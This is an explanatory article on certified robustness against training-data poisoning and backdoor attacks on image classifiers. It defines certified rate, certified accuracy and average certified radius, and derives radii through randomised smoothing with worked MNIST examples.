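# Certified rate and certified accuracy in defences against data poisoning and backdoor attacks

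## What poisoning and backdoor attacks do, and what a certified defence promises

Researchers use certified rate and certified accuracy to grade defences against tampering with a machine-learning model's training data. The certified rate is the share of test cases where tampering up to a stated limit provably could not have changed the model's answer. The certified accuracy is the share where this is proven and the answer is also correct.

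The models are classifiers, programs that take an input, such as a small picture, and return one label from a fixed list. A training procedure derives the classifier's rules from a training set, which is a collection of labelled inputs. MNIST, a dataset used throughout this literature, consists of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, labelled 0 to 9. It has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for measuring how often the trained classifier labels new digits correctly. A test input is any new image that the classifier has to label.

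Training data often comes from strangers. Spam filters, product recommenders and detectors of fake reviews, for example, all learn from what their users submit (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*). In a data poisoning attack, the attacker uses this access to alter, add or remove training examples in order to change what the trained model predicts.

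### Three attacks on a digit reader

In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels. If someone relabels a few hundred images of a 1 as 7, a classifier trained on them may start reading ones as sevens. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a spam version, in which the attacker flags legitimate emails as spam and marks spam as harmless until a particular message gets through. Every large dataset also contains honest labelling mistakes, and many training methods cope with them well. An attacker's flips do more damage because the attacker picks them to exploit the learning algorithm.

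Poisoning can also work through the images themselves. To make one particular handwritten 1 pass as a 7, an attacker can add a few sevens to the training set, with their pixels altered slightly so that the classifier learns to group that 1 with the sevens. The attacker never changes the target image. The added images are correctly labelled, so researchers call this a clean-label attack, and a person looking through the data would probably notice nothing wrong. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this targeted poisoning from an older kind that lowers overall accuracy. The older kind is easier to notice because the model's owner can measure the damage on a set of trusted images.

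In a backdoor attack, the attacker puts a pattern, called a trigger, on some training examples and later on a test input. In the survey's example, the attacker stamps a black square in the bottom right corner of some training images and relabels them all as 0. The resulting classifier classifies ordinary digits about as well as before, so a check on clean images reveals little, but it classifies any digit with the black square as a 0. Triggers can also be much less conspicuous. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020), which presents one of the first certified defences against backdoors, cites attacks that change a single pixel and others that blend a fixed noise pattern faintly into the whole image. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker puts the trigger only on training images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone.

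Poisoning and backdoor attacks differ from evasion attacks, in which the attacker makes small changes to a test input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, without altering the training data. These changed inputs are called adversarial examples. The main technique for certifying against poisoning began as a defence against them.

### Why tests against known attacks did not settle the matter

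Most defences against backdoors are empirical. Their designers study existing attacks, build a method on some regularity they find, and report how few attacks get through. Neural Cleanse, an influential early example, searches for a pattern that would make the model assign a given label to images. It repeats the search for every label and treats an anomalous result as the attacker's trigger. Other researchers found that it misses triggers whose size, shape or position differs from those it was designed to find. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, cite that failure as a sign of a coming "cat-and-mouse game", in which attackers read about each new defence and then defeat it. They wanted a certified defence to end this cycle.

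Researchers had good reason to seek certified defences, because later attacks had often broken heuristic ones. This had already happened with defences against adversarial examples. The usual remedy for label flipping was sanitisation, which means finding suspicious training examples and removing or relabelling them, but Rosenfeld and colleagues cite work showing that a strong enough attacker often gets past it. Other methods filter out backdoored images by their unusual internal representations, but a fairly simple countermeasure makes those representations look normal. Li and colleagues wrote in the revised version of their survey that later attacks had bypassed almost all the empirical backdoor defences.

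Evaluation has improved since, though less than one would hope. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. About 58 per cent of the defences had been tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and plans around it. Of the five attacks that these papers used most, the newest dated from 2021. Over 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. Abad and colleagues then ran more than a dozen defences themselves. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only Metasift suppressed the attacks and left the classifier usable. BadNets, the oldest and simplest backdoor attack, still succeeded 93.8 per cent of the time against another defence.

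Some of that is a failure to scale rather than defeat by a clever attacker, though certified defences also rely on the same small datasets. In both cases, a good test result covered only the conditions tested. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) starts from the same complaint that a developer who follows best practice and installs the latest defences still has no guarantee.

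### What a certificate states

The idea that made proofs possible is a change in what counts as the input. Ordinarily one thinks of a classifier as a function of a picture, with training as something that happened earlier. The certification papers fold the two together. Write D for the training set and x for the test input, and let f(D, x) be the label that comes out when one trains on D and then classifies x. Poisoning is now a change to one argument of f, and a backdoor attack is a change to both. A certificate is a proof that

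f(D′, x′) = f(D, x) for every tampered pair (D′, x′) within a stated distance of (D, x).

Wang et al. (2020) and Rosenfeld et al. (2020) set the problem up this way, and Rose and Oprea (2026) still do in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. Training usually involves randomness, such as in the order of the examples, so f may give different labels on different runs. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, remove this randomness by sorting the examples and fixing the random seed, while Rose and Oprea average over it.

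A certificate has to hold for every tampered pair, and there can be far too many to check one by one. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) count the models that a brute-force check would have to train. If an attacker may have contributed up to two of 13 training examples, the count is 92. With up to ten suspect examples out of 1,000, it is around 10²³. A proof usually covers all these cases at once by overestimating what the attacker can achieve. The method of Drews and colleagues is therefore sound but incomplete, meaning that its certificates are always correct but an input that fails to get one may still be robust. The method in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to close that gap, so that a missing certificate would mean that a successful attack exists.

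Every certificate rests on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change and by how much. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) treats the threat model as the precondition of the proof, and the postcondition is the property proved, such as an unchanged or correct label. Rose and Oprea's threat model has four limits: the number of training examples altered, how far the features (here, pixels) of each may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. Their attacker can replace examples but cannot add or delete any. Levine and Feizi's attacker can add and delete examples, and can alter an example in any way.

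The threat model also defines the distance used to measure tampering. Rosenfeld and colleagues count the labels on which two training sets differ. Levine and Feizi count the examples that appear in one set but not the other, so an altered image counts twice, once for the removed original and once for its replacement. Wang and colleagues count changed pixels and labels across the training set and the test input together. The certified radius is the largest distance at which the proof holds, so a radius of 10 means something different under each of these measures.

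Some certificates come with a confidence level. Rosenfeld and colleagues don't need one, because they calculate bounds on the relevant probabilities. Wang and colleagues estimate these probabilities by training many times on randomised data, and they report certificates at 99.9 per cent confidence. This is the probability, over the defender's own random draws, that the certificate is valid, and it doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

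Each of these guarantees applies to a single test input. Earlier work by Steinhardt and colleagues (2017) gave a guarantee about average accuracy, assuming that test data and clean training data come from the same source. Average accuracy can stay high even if an attacker causes a wrong prediction on the one input that matters to someone. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the example of loan and parole decisions, where a guarantee for the population does little to reassure the individual.

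### What it leaves out

A certificate of this kind shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every image a 7 has an unlimited radius on every input, because no poisoning can change its answers. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) uses much the same example to explain why it certifies correctness instead, which is a stronger guarantee but requires an assumption about which family of rules contains the true one. Work on smoothed classifiers usually takes the simpler approach of counting how many certified answers on labelled test data are correct.

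A certificate covers only attacks within its threat model. A proof about flipped labels gives no protection against someone who edits pixels, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only triggers of limited magnitude. Some backdoors bypass the training data. Li and colleagues describe attackers who run the victim's training platform or supply a finished model with altered weights, whereas the defences here assume that the defender carries out the training. According to the survey, certified defences generally perform worse in practice than empirical ones because real conditions usually violate the assumptions behind the certificates.

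### Why a radius around poisoned data is useful

The defender computes the radius around the training set in hand, which the attacker may already have altered. A proof that further tampering would make no difference may therefore seem useless.

A certificate computed on a poisoned training set also covers the clean set if the attack is within the certified radius, because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker has flipped nine labels in the defender's training set D, and the certificate for some test input has a radius of 12 flips. The clean set is nine flips from D, so the certificate guarantees that training on it would have given the same prediction. The defender doesn't need to know which labels are false. The definition used by Drews and colleagues also works backward from the possibly poisoned set. If an attacker may have contributed ten unknown examples, they consider the training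 set and every version of it with ten examples removed, and ask whether all of them lead to the same label.

The defender does need to estimate the size of the attack. If the attacker had flipped 15 labels, the radius of 12 would guarantee nothing about the clean set. An attacker can also choose flips that shrink the radius, so that fewer predictions can be certified, but flips that stay within the radius cannot produce a false certificate. The comparison is always with the same defended training procedure run on clean data, and that procedure may be less accurate than ordinary training.

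Certificates against backdoors differ in which arguments of f can vary in the proof. Weber and colleagues compare training on images with and without the trigger patterns, and hold the test image fixed. Their certificate guarantees that a test image carrying the trigger gets the label it would have got if the training images had carried none. That label could still be wrong if the trigger hides part of the digit. Wang and colleagues let the test image vary as well, so their certificate can guarantee the label that the image would have got without the trigger, from a model trained on images without triggers.

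### Randomised smoothing

Most of the certificates in the coming sections rely on randomised smoothing, which began as a defence against evasion attacks. In 2017 Cao and Gong proposed, as an empirical defence, classifying many noisy copies of a test image and taking a majority vote. Lecuyer and colleagues then derived the first guarantee for such votes, and in 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the tightest possible one for Gaussian noise. Two slightly different inputs become hard to tell apart once enough noise is added, so the votes cannot change much between them, and a large majority stays a majority. This holds however erratic the underlying classifier is, because the guarantee depends only on how consistently it votes on noisy copies of the input. The same argument applies to any function of any input, including f(D, x), so the training data can be randomised too. Rosenfeld and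 colleagues randomised the training labels, and Wang and colleagues added noise to the training images, the labels and the test image. For poisoning, the base classifier is the ordinary training procedure together with the model it produces, and the smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often under the noise. The vote can take a lot of computation, because each noisy copy of the training set needs its own training run. Wang and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks to certify a classifier that learned from 100 digits.

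## Certified radius, certified rate and certified accuracy: definitions

Certified rate and certified accuracy count the test inputs with a large enough certified radius, so people can compare how defences perform over a whole test set.

Take n test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, and let ŷᵢ be the label that the defended classifier returns for xᵢ. The certified radius Rᵢ is the largest amount of tampering for which the method proves that ŷᵢ cannot change. When the votes are too evenly split to support an answer, the classifier abstains, and that input has neither a label nor a radius. For any amount of tampering r,

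certified rate at r = (number of inputs with Rᵢ ≥ r) ÷ n

certified accuracy at r = (number of inputs with Rᵢ ≥ r and ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ÷ n.

An abstention counts towards the denominator, n, but never towards the numerator. r is in the same unit as the radius, so a certified accuracy quoted without r and its unit means very little.

Because an answer may survive more tampering than the method can prove, both figures can understate how stable the classifier is.

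### A worked example

Suppose we run a smoothed classifier on ten images of digits and measure the radius in flipped training labels. The classifier abstains on one image. The other nine have radii of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5. Two of the nine answers are wrong, one on an image with radius 1 and the other on the image with radius 3.

A radius of 0 means that the classifier gave an answer, but there is no proof that the answer would stay the same if even one label were flipped. At r = 0, all nine answered images count, so the certified rate is 90 per cent. Seven of those answers are right, so the certified accuracy is 70 per cent. At r = 2, five images count, with radii 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5, so the certified rate is 50 per cent. The answer for the radius-3 image is wrong, so the certified accuracy is 40 per cent.

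| Flipped labels, r | Certified rate | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the training data were clean when the defender computed these radii, the 40 per cent guarantees that at least four of the ten images will still be classified correctly, whichever two labels an attacker later flips. The actual worst case may be milder, because the attacker has to use the same two flips against every image. The collective certificates described in a later section make use of this constraint. If the data had already been poisoned by up to two flips, the 40 per cent means that four images are classified correctly and that the attack did not change those classifications.

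### Wrong answers that an attacker cannot change

Certified accuracy can never exceed certified rate, because every input that counts towards the accuracy also counts towards the rate. The difference between them is the share of inputs on which the classifier is wrong and an attacker provably cannot change its prediction. If the training set has already been poisoned by an attack no larger than r, the defended classifier would have made these errors on clean data too, so finding and removing the poison would not correct them.

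The difference cannot increase as r grows, because an input that is not certified at one radius is not certified at any larger one. The accuracy at r is therefore at least the rate at r minus the difference at r = 0. This lower bound is useful when a paper reports the rate at every radius but the accuracy only at r = 0. In the example, the accuracy at r = 2 must be at least 30 per cent, and the true value is 40 per cent.

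A defender can compute the certified rate on any set of inputs, including new, unlabelled emails, because it depends only on the radii, but certified accuracy also requires correct labels from a source that the attacker cannot reach.

A high certified rate does not by itself show that a defence is good, because a classifier can achieve one without learning anything. For instance, a classifier that labels every image a 7 has a certified rate of 100 per cent at every radius. Its certified accuracy at every radius is the share of test images that are sevens, which is about 10 per cent on MNIST.

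Certified accuracy is harder to inflate, but the constant classifier also sets a baseline for it, which is high when there are few classes. Wang and colleagues tested their backdoor certificates only on the digits 1 and 7. They certified 36 per cent of test images as correctly classified when an attacker may change any two pixels or labels across the training set and the test image. Ones and sevens are about equally common in MNIST, so a classifier that always answers 1 would have a higher certified accuracy, about 50 per cent, at every radius. Wang and colleagues don't make this comparison, though they do conclude that existing smoothing methods have limited effectiveness against backdoors. Their result still shows that such a certificate is possible for a classifier that learns from its data.

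### The curve and the average radius

Researchers usually plot certified accuracy against r. At r = 0, where the defender asks for no protection, certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right, with abstentions counted as failures. Comparing this value with the accuracy of ordinary training shows how much accuracy the defence loses when there is no attack. If ordinary training gets 95 per cent of the digits right and the curve starts at 70 per cent, the noise and the abstentions have lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points.

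From there the curve can only fall or stay level. It falls in steps when the radius counts whole labels, pixels or examples. When the radius measures a distance, such as the ℓ2 size of a trigger, the curve is smoother but may drop suddenly to zero. Weber and colleagues found that certified accuracy declined as the radius grew and then dropped in this way, as researchers had already seen with evasion attacks. The drop occurs because the number of votes is finite. Even a unanimous vote among 1,000 trained models leaves some doubt about how the next one would vote, so it supports only a limited radius. This maximum is the same for every input with a unanimous vote, and no input is certified beyond it.

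Weber and colleagues also found that stronger noise lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones. The curves for two noise levels can therefore cross, in which case neither level is better at every radius. If a paper reports certified accuracy at only one radius, choosing a different radius could reverse the ranking.

The average certified radius reduces the curve to one number. In the version common in work on evasion attacks, wrong answers and abstentions contribute zero:

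average certified radius = (sum of Rᵢ over the correctly classified inputs) ÷ n.

In the example, the correct answers have radii 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 5, which add up to 12, so the average over ten images is 1.2 flipped labels. Adding the certified accuracies at r = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives the same number (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1), because an image with radius 5 is counted in five of those terms. For a radius that varies continuously, the average is the area under the certified accuracy curve. Counting the wrong answers too raises the average to 1.6, which is the corresponding sum for the certified rate.

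The average doesn't depend on a choice of r, but a few very stable inputs can dominate it. A classifier that got nine of the ten images wrong and had a radius of 12 on the tenth would also average 1.2, though few people would consider the two equally good. The program that always answers 7 has an infinite average if the test set contains even one seven, unless the method caps the radius, for instance at the size of the training set.

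### Where the term "certified rate" comes from

The term "certified accuracy" comes from the literature on evasion attacks. "Certified rate" seems to have entered work on backdoors with the first version of the RAB paper, in which Weber and colleagues defined three measures. Prediction accuracy is the share of inputs classified correctly. The certified rate is the share of inputs whose radius exceeds r, and the certified accuracy is the share that meet this condition and are also classified correctly. The certified rate suits that paper's certificate because it measures how often the poisoned and clean models provably agree, whether or not they are right. It cannot be lower than the certified accuracy, and in that version's CIFAR-10 tables it is higher.

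A revised version of the paper defines only certified accuracy and fixes r at the size of the planted trigger. Weber and colleagues describe certified accuracy as the share of predictions that match the true label and are provably the same as after clean training. They compare it with empirical robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model predicts correctly in the experiment, whether or not those predictions are certified. Certified accuracy cannot be higher, because it counts a subset of the same correct predictions.

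The two terms then moved into federated learning, in which many participants (called clients) train a shared model while each keeps its own data. A malicious client can plant a backdoor by sending poisoned updates to the shared model. In *CRFL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) presented what they describe as the first general framework for certifying federated learning against such backdoors. Bo Li co-wrote both papers, which may explain the shared vocabulary. The code released with *CRFL* smooths the trained model's parameters, then plots "certified accuracy and certified rate" as two separate quantities for each of three datasets.

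*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) defines the certified rate less carefully, as the average proportion of test samples that are certifiably robust, up to a threshold radius. Taken literally, this is an average over a range of attack sizes, whereas the RAB definition gives the rate at a single size. In the ten-image example, the rate at r = 2 is 50 per cent, but the average of the rates at 0, 1 and 2 is 70 per cent. The 2024 definition may be a loose phrasing of the ordinary one, but the wording doesn't make this clear. The paper also states that a higher certified rate indicates higher robustness. This is true in the narrow sense that answers change less, but the constant classifier is the most robust in that sense.

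### Choices that make published figures differ

Two papers can report certified accuracy at r = 2 in the same unit and still have counted differently. These differences in counting can double the reported numbers, though some have no effect.

Definitions differ on whether an input whose radius is exactly r counts. Wang and colleagues count it, since they require a radius "no smaller than" the given number of pixels and labels. This fits their certificate, which covers tampering up to and including the radius. Weber and colleagues require the radius to be strictly larger, which fits the guarantee in their RAB paper, as it covers only tampering smaller than the radius. Applying one paper's rule to the other's radii is a mistake, but it is harmless when the distance is continuous, because exact ties almost never happen. Ties are common when radii are whole numbers. In the example, three of the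 ten images have a radius of exactly 2, and excluding them with a strict inequality would cut the certified accuracy at r = 2 from 40 per cent to 10.

Abstentions cause a similar problem at r = 0. In the first version of their paper, Weber and colleagues gave an abstention a radius of 0, so under their strict inequality it never counts as certified. If the inequality is non-strict and the radius is still 0, every abstention counts towards the certified rate at r = 0, and the rate is 100 per cent for any classifier. Dropping abstentions from n would raise every figure and reward a classifier for abstaining on difficult inputs.

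| Way of counting the ten images | Rate, r = 0 | Accuracy, r = 0 | Rate, r = 2 | Accuracy, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rᵢ ≥ r, abstention never certified | 90% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Rᵢ > r, abstention never certified | 70% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Rᵢ ≥ r, abstention given radius 0 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Rᵢ ≥ r, abstention left out of n | 100% | 78% | 56% | 44% |

The choice of test inputs can matter more than either of these. Most papers use the whole test set or a random part of it, but in the revised RAB paper the denominator contains only triggered inputs on which the attack had succeeded against an undefended model. Such inputs are probably harder to protect than average. If an attack on the ten images had worked only on the abstention and the images with radii 0 and 1, the certified accuracy at r = 2 over those five would be zero. Both denominators are valid, but it makes no sense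 to put the two figures in the same column of a table, because the first gives the share of all inputs that the defence protects and the second gives the share of an attacker's successes that it provably prevents.

Testing on a random sample of inputs also introduces sampling error. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 test digits, so their 36 per cent could easily be about three points too high or too low as an estimate for all such digits. Their 99.9 per cent confidence level doesn't cover this error, because it applies only to the radii of the digits they tested.

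### Certified detection

Some papers on backdoors report a different kind of certified figure. *CBD* (2023), short for certified backdoor detector, checks whether a trained model contains a backdoor. It uses ideas from randomised smoothing to guarantee that it will detect any backdoor that meets certain conditions. A certified detection figure therefore counts attacked models that the detector is guaranteed to detect, whereas certified rate and certified accuracy count test inputs to one model.

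A detector that raised the alarm for every model would have a perfect detection guarantee but be useless, as *CBD* points out. A second guarantee is therefore needed on the false positive rate, which is the probability of raising the alarm for a model without a backdoor. It reveals that such a detector is useless, much as certified accuracy does for a classifier that always answers 7. The detector compares the suspect model with a calibration set of N reference values, some of which it may treat as outliers, and the user chooses a significance level α, such as 5 per cent. The false positive rate has an upper bound that converges to α as N grows.

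Neither kind of figure can replace the other. If a detector is certain to catch a backdoor, its user still has to discard or repair the model, and has no guarantee about the label of any particular image. A smoothed classifier with a certified accuracy of 40 per cent gives correct and stable answers on that share of test inputs, but this does not establish whether anyone tampered with the training data. *CBD* describes the two guarantees as complementary, and a defender could use both.

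## Deriving a radius counted in perturbed pixels and labels

Certified rate and certified accuracy are calculated from radii, so they are only as reliable as the argument that turns a set of votes into a radius. The easiest version of that argument to follow uses discrete noise, which replaces whole values at random. Wang and colleagues used this noise against backdoors, building on a proof in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019). Lee and colleagues wrote the proof for evasion attacks, but it works for any list of values.

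### One list of entries, one kind of noise

Wang and colleagues put every value the attacker could change into one list, which covers the pixels of the training images, the training labels and the pixels of the test image. They trained on 100 digits of 784 pixels each, so the list has 78,400 training pixels, 100 labels and 784 test pixels, or 79,284 entries. They converted grey pixels to black or white and used only the digits 1 and 7, so each entry has two possible values.

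The noise acts on each entry separately, keeping it with probability β and otherwise replacing it with a different value chosen at random. If an entry has d possible values, each of the others comes up with probability (1 − β)/(d − 1). With two values, a replacement is a flip. Wang and colleagues set β = 0.9, so a noisy copy has on average 7,840 flipped training pixels, 10 flipped labels and 78 flipped test pixels. Each noisy copy gives one vote for a label. The top label is the one that gets the most votes over all possible draws of the noise, and p is its share of the votes.

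In practice the defender has to estimate p from a limited number of training runs and use a cautious lower bound. The derivation is the same either way, so we assume for now that p is known.

### The worst classifier that fits the votes

Suppose an attacker changes one entry, such as the label of one training image. If noise is added to the original list, that entry has its original value in 90 per cent of draws and the attacker's value in the other 10 per cent. If noise is added to the tampered list, these figures swap. The attack therefore makes every noisy list with the attacker's value in that entry nine times as likely, and every noisy list with the original value there one ninth as likely.

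The defender knows how often the top label wins but not on which noisy lists, so a proof has to allow for the worst case. In the worst case, the base classifier gives the top label on the noisy lists that the attack makes less likely, and some other label on as many as possible of the lists that the attack makes more likely.

Take p = 95 per cent. The worst classifier gives the top label on all the draws that show the original value (90 points) and on half of the draws that show the attacker's value (5 points). After the attack, the first group shrinks from 90 points to 10 and the second grows from 5 to 45. The top label still has 55 per cent of the votes, so the answer cannot change. With p = 94 per cent, the same calculation gives 10 + 36 = 46 per cent, and there is no certificate. The top label keeps exactly half the votes when

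0.1 + 9 × (p − 0.9) = 0.5, which gives p = 0.9444.

A radius of 1 therefore requires a vote share above 94.44 per cent.

For two changed entries, sort the noisy lists by how many of the two show the attacker's value.

| Entries showing the attacker's value | Share of draws, original list | Share of draws, tampered list | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 1% | 81 times rarer |
| 1 | 18% | 18% | none |
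| 2 | 1% | 81% | 81 times likelier |

The worst classifier assigns the top label to all of the first two groups before any of the third. Those two groups make up 99 per cent of draws before the attack and 19 per cent after it. To reach 50 per cent after the attack, the top label needs another 31 points from the third group, where each point before the attack becomes 81 points after it. That requires 31/81 = 0.38 points before the attack, so the threshold is 99.38 per cent. With three changed entries, there are four groups, and the first three hold 99.9 per cent of draws before the attack and 27.1 per cent after it. The remaining 22.9 points require 22.9/729 = 0.03 points before the attack, so the threshold is 99.93 per cent.

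Counting the votes against the top label gives a shortcut. To overturn the answer, these votes must make up half of the draws after the attack, and they cost least where every changed entry shows the attacker's value. Each such draw is 9ʳ times rarer on the original list, so for β = 0.9 the threshold is

1 − 1/(2 × 9ʳ).

The formula holds up to r = 6. At r = 7, the first group to be filled contains less than half of the draws after the attack, so some of the votes have to go in the next group.

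| Radius, r | Threshold for p, β = 0.9 | Threshold for p, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94444 | 0.87500 |
| 2 | 0.99383 | 0.96875 |
| 3 | 0.99931 | 0.99219 |

This way of filling the groups is a form of the Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933), which gives the best test for deciding which of two probability distributions an observation came from. For a fixed rate of false alarms, the best test raises an alarm on the outcomes whose probability increases by the largest factor from the first distribution to the second. Here the distributions are the noisy versions of the original and tampered lists, and a vote against the top label counts as an alarm, so the worst base classifier is the best possible detector of the attack.

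Comparing the top label's share of the votes with one half works for two classes. With more classes, the test is still safe because no other label can beat one with more than half the votes, but it can miss stable predictions where the top label wins with less than half.

No better bound is possible without knowing more about the base classifier, because a classifier could have the worst-case arrangement. An ordinary trained network is unlikely to have it. Lee and colleagues measured the gap between certified and actual robustness for evasion attacks on black-and-white MNIST images, where they could try every change of one or two pixels. At a radius of 1, they certified 92.1 per cent of test images as correct, and the exhaustive search gave 95.4 per cent. At a radius of 2, the figures were 77.4 and 92.6 per cent, so about 15 per cent of test images were robust but not certified. A similar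 search over Wang and colleagues' list would require checking about 3.1 billion pairs of entries and retraining the models for nearly all of them.

### Choosing the noise

Stronger noise lowers the thresholds, as the column for β = 0.8 shows, but it also corrupts more of the data, so the base classifier votes less consistently and p falls.

The damage depends on the data as well as on β. A black-and-white digit is mostly black background, and flipping a tenth of its pixels scatters white specks over the image. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, describe a much worse case in network data, where each entry records whether two nodes are linked. In one dataset of 2,810 nodes with an average of six links each, flipping 1 per cent of the entries would add about 28 random links per node. They therefore flip ones and zeros at different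 rates, and their certificate has separate limits for entries an attacker switches on and entries he switches off. The certificate was designed for evasion attacks, but the same adjustment would make sense for training images with large empty areas.

### One budget for pixels and labels

The radius in Wang and colleagues' certificate limits the total number of changes to training pixels, training labels and test pixels. With a radius of 2, for example, an attacker may change two training pixels, two training labels, one of each, or one training pixel and one test pixel. The changes can be anywhere, in the same training image or in different ones.

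A radius of 2 is very small for a backdoor attack. An attacker might turn one pixel white in a single training image, change that image's label, and later turn the same pixel white in the test image. If the pixel was black in both images, the attack makes three changes, one more than the radius allows. A clean-label version makes only two, so it is covered. Stamping the pixel on a second training image would add another change. Real backdoor attacks usually stamp many images, so a certificate of this size rules out only the smallest ones.

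The single budget also requires every entry to have the same number of possible values. Wang and colleagues assume this for simplicity, and it holds for their black-and-white images of ones and sevens. With 256 grey levels and β = 0.9, the noise would produce the attacker's exact shade in only one draw in 2,550, and the threshold for one changed pixel would rise from 94.44 to 99.98 per cent. With black-and-white pixels but all ten digits, one changed label would need 99.38 per cent, as much as two changed pixels. A radius of 2 would then have to hold for the most damaging mixture of pixel and label changes.

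Rose and Oprea found the same limitation in BagFlip, a later defence that combines this kind of noise with random subsampling of the training data. BagFlip can certify against changed labels only if pixels and labels have equally many possible values and the noise flips both at the same rate. Rose and Oprea's framework sets separate limits and noise for pixels and labels. This also makes practical sense, because a digit is usually still legible with a tenth of its pixels flipped, whereas the classifier can learn which digit it is only from the label. In their experiments, adding label noise improved on plain subsampling only for tasks with two classes.

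### Why more training data does not enlarge the radius

The thresholds depend on r and β but not on the length of the list. An entry that the attacker leaves alone has the same noise before and after the attack, so only the r changed entries can change the probability of a noisy list. Lee and colleagues grouped the noisy lists by their distance from both the original and the tampered input, so the computation grew with the size of the input. For ImageNet photographs, it took about four days for each radius and noise level. Bojchevski and colleagues showed that for two-valued entries it is enough to look at the r changed ones, which leaves only r + 1 groups, as in the table for r = 2.

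Training on all 13,007 ones and sevens in the MNIST training set would therefore leave the threshold for a radius of 2 at 99.38 per cent, although the list would grow to about 10 million entries. One false label should matter less among 13,000 than among 100, but the proof cannot use that fact because it assumes nothing about how the base classifier learns. It has to cover a classifier that always outputs the label of one particular training example, which is equally fragile at any size of training set.

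More data can still help indirectly by making the votes more consistent, but there is little room for improvement, since increasing the radius from 2 to 3 requires raising p from 99.38 to 99.93 per cent. Meanwhile, an attacker who supplies 1 per cent of the examples controls one image in a dataset of 100 and 130 in a dataset of 13,000.

### Flipping only the labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues certified against hundreds of changes by considering only attacks on labels and choosing a base classifier simple enough to analyse. Their method flips each training label at random with probability q and leaves the images unchanged. The radius is the number of labels an attacker can flip without changing the prediction. For two classes, this is the same noise as before with q = 1 − β, and the same thresholds apply.

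They also give a simpler bound, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This quantity measures how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart. For two sets of labels that differ in r places, it equals r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q), so every extra flip by the attacker adds the same amount. Combined with a general guarantee for smoothed classifiers, this certifies any r up to

−ln(4p(1 − p)) ÷ [2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)].

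The formula gives only about half the radius of the tight bound. For example, with q = 0.1 and a vote share of 99.5 per cent, it gives 1.11, which rounds down to one flip, whereas the Neyman-Pearson thresholds above give two. Rosenfeld and colleagues likewise found that the tight bound certifies roughly twice as many flips for a given vote share, but it can require a lot of computation in advance.

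The size of the training set doesn't appear in this formula either. A radius of hundreds of flips requires p to be extremely close to 1. At q = 0.4, for example, a radius of 500 requires that at most about 10⁻³⁶ of the votes go against the top label. Training models and counting their votes can't establish a share that small, so Rosenfeld and colleagues bound it mathematically.

### A classifier that needs no retraining

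Their base classifier is least-squares regression, which fits a linear formula to the labels, coded as 0 and 1. It works on features, a short list of numbers that summarises each image. Put the training features in a matrix X, with one row per example, the labels in a vector y, and the test image's features in a row h. The fitted score for the test image is

h(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

and the classifier answers 1 if the score is at least ½. The number λ controls regularisation, which keeps the fit from reacting too strongly to individual examples.

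Everything to the left of y depends only on the features, so the score is a weighted sum of the training labels, w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ. Each weight measures how much its training example counts for this test image. For example, three training examples with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and labels 1, 1 and 0 give a score of 0.8, so the answer is 1. If the first label flips to 0, we can subtract its weight to get the new score of 0.3 without retraining, and the answer becomes 0.

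Under random flips, the score is a sum of independent random terms. The Chernoff bound, a standard tool for such sums, limits the probability that the total ends up on the wrong side of ½. For any t > 0, the probability that the classifier answers 0 is at most

e^(t/2) × the product over all i of the average of e^(−twᵢỹᵢ),

where ỹᵢ is the i-th label after the random flip. If yᵢ = 1, the average is q + (1 − q)e^(−twᵢ); if yᵢ = 0, it is (1 − q) + qe^(−twᵢ). A computer searches for the t that makes the bound smallest, subtracts the result from 1 to get a guaranteed p for the answer 1, and puts p into the radius formula. It checks the answer 0 in the same way with −t. If neither bound is below one half, the classifier still answers but claims a radius of 0.

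With more than two classes, a random flip picks one of the other labels, and the method compares the classes in pairs.

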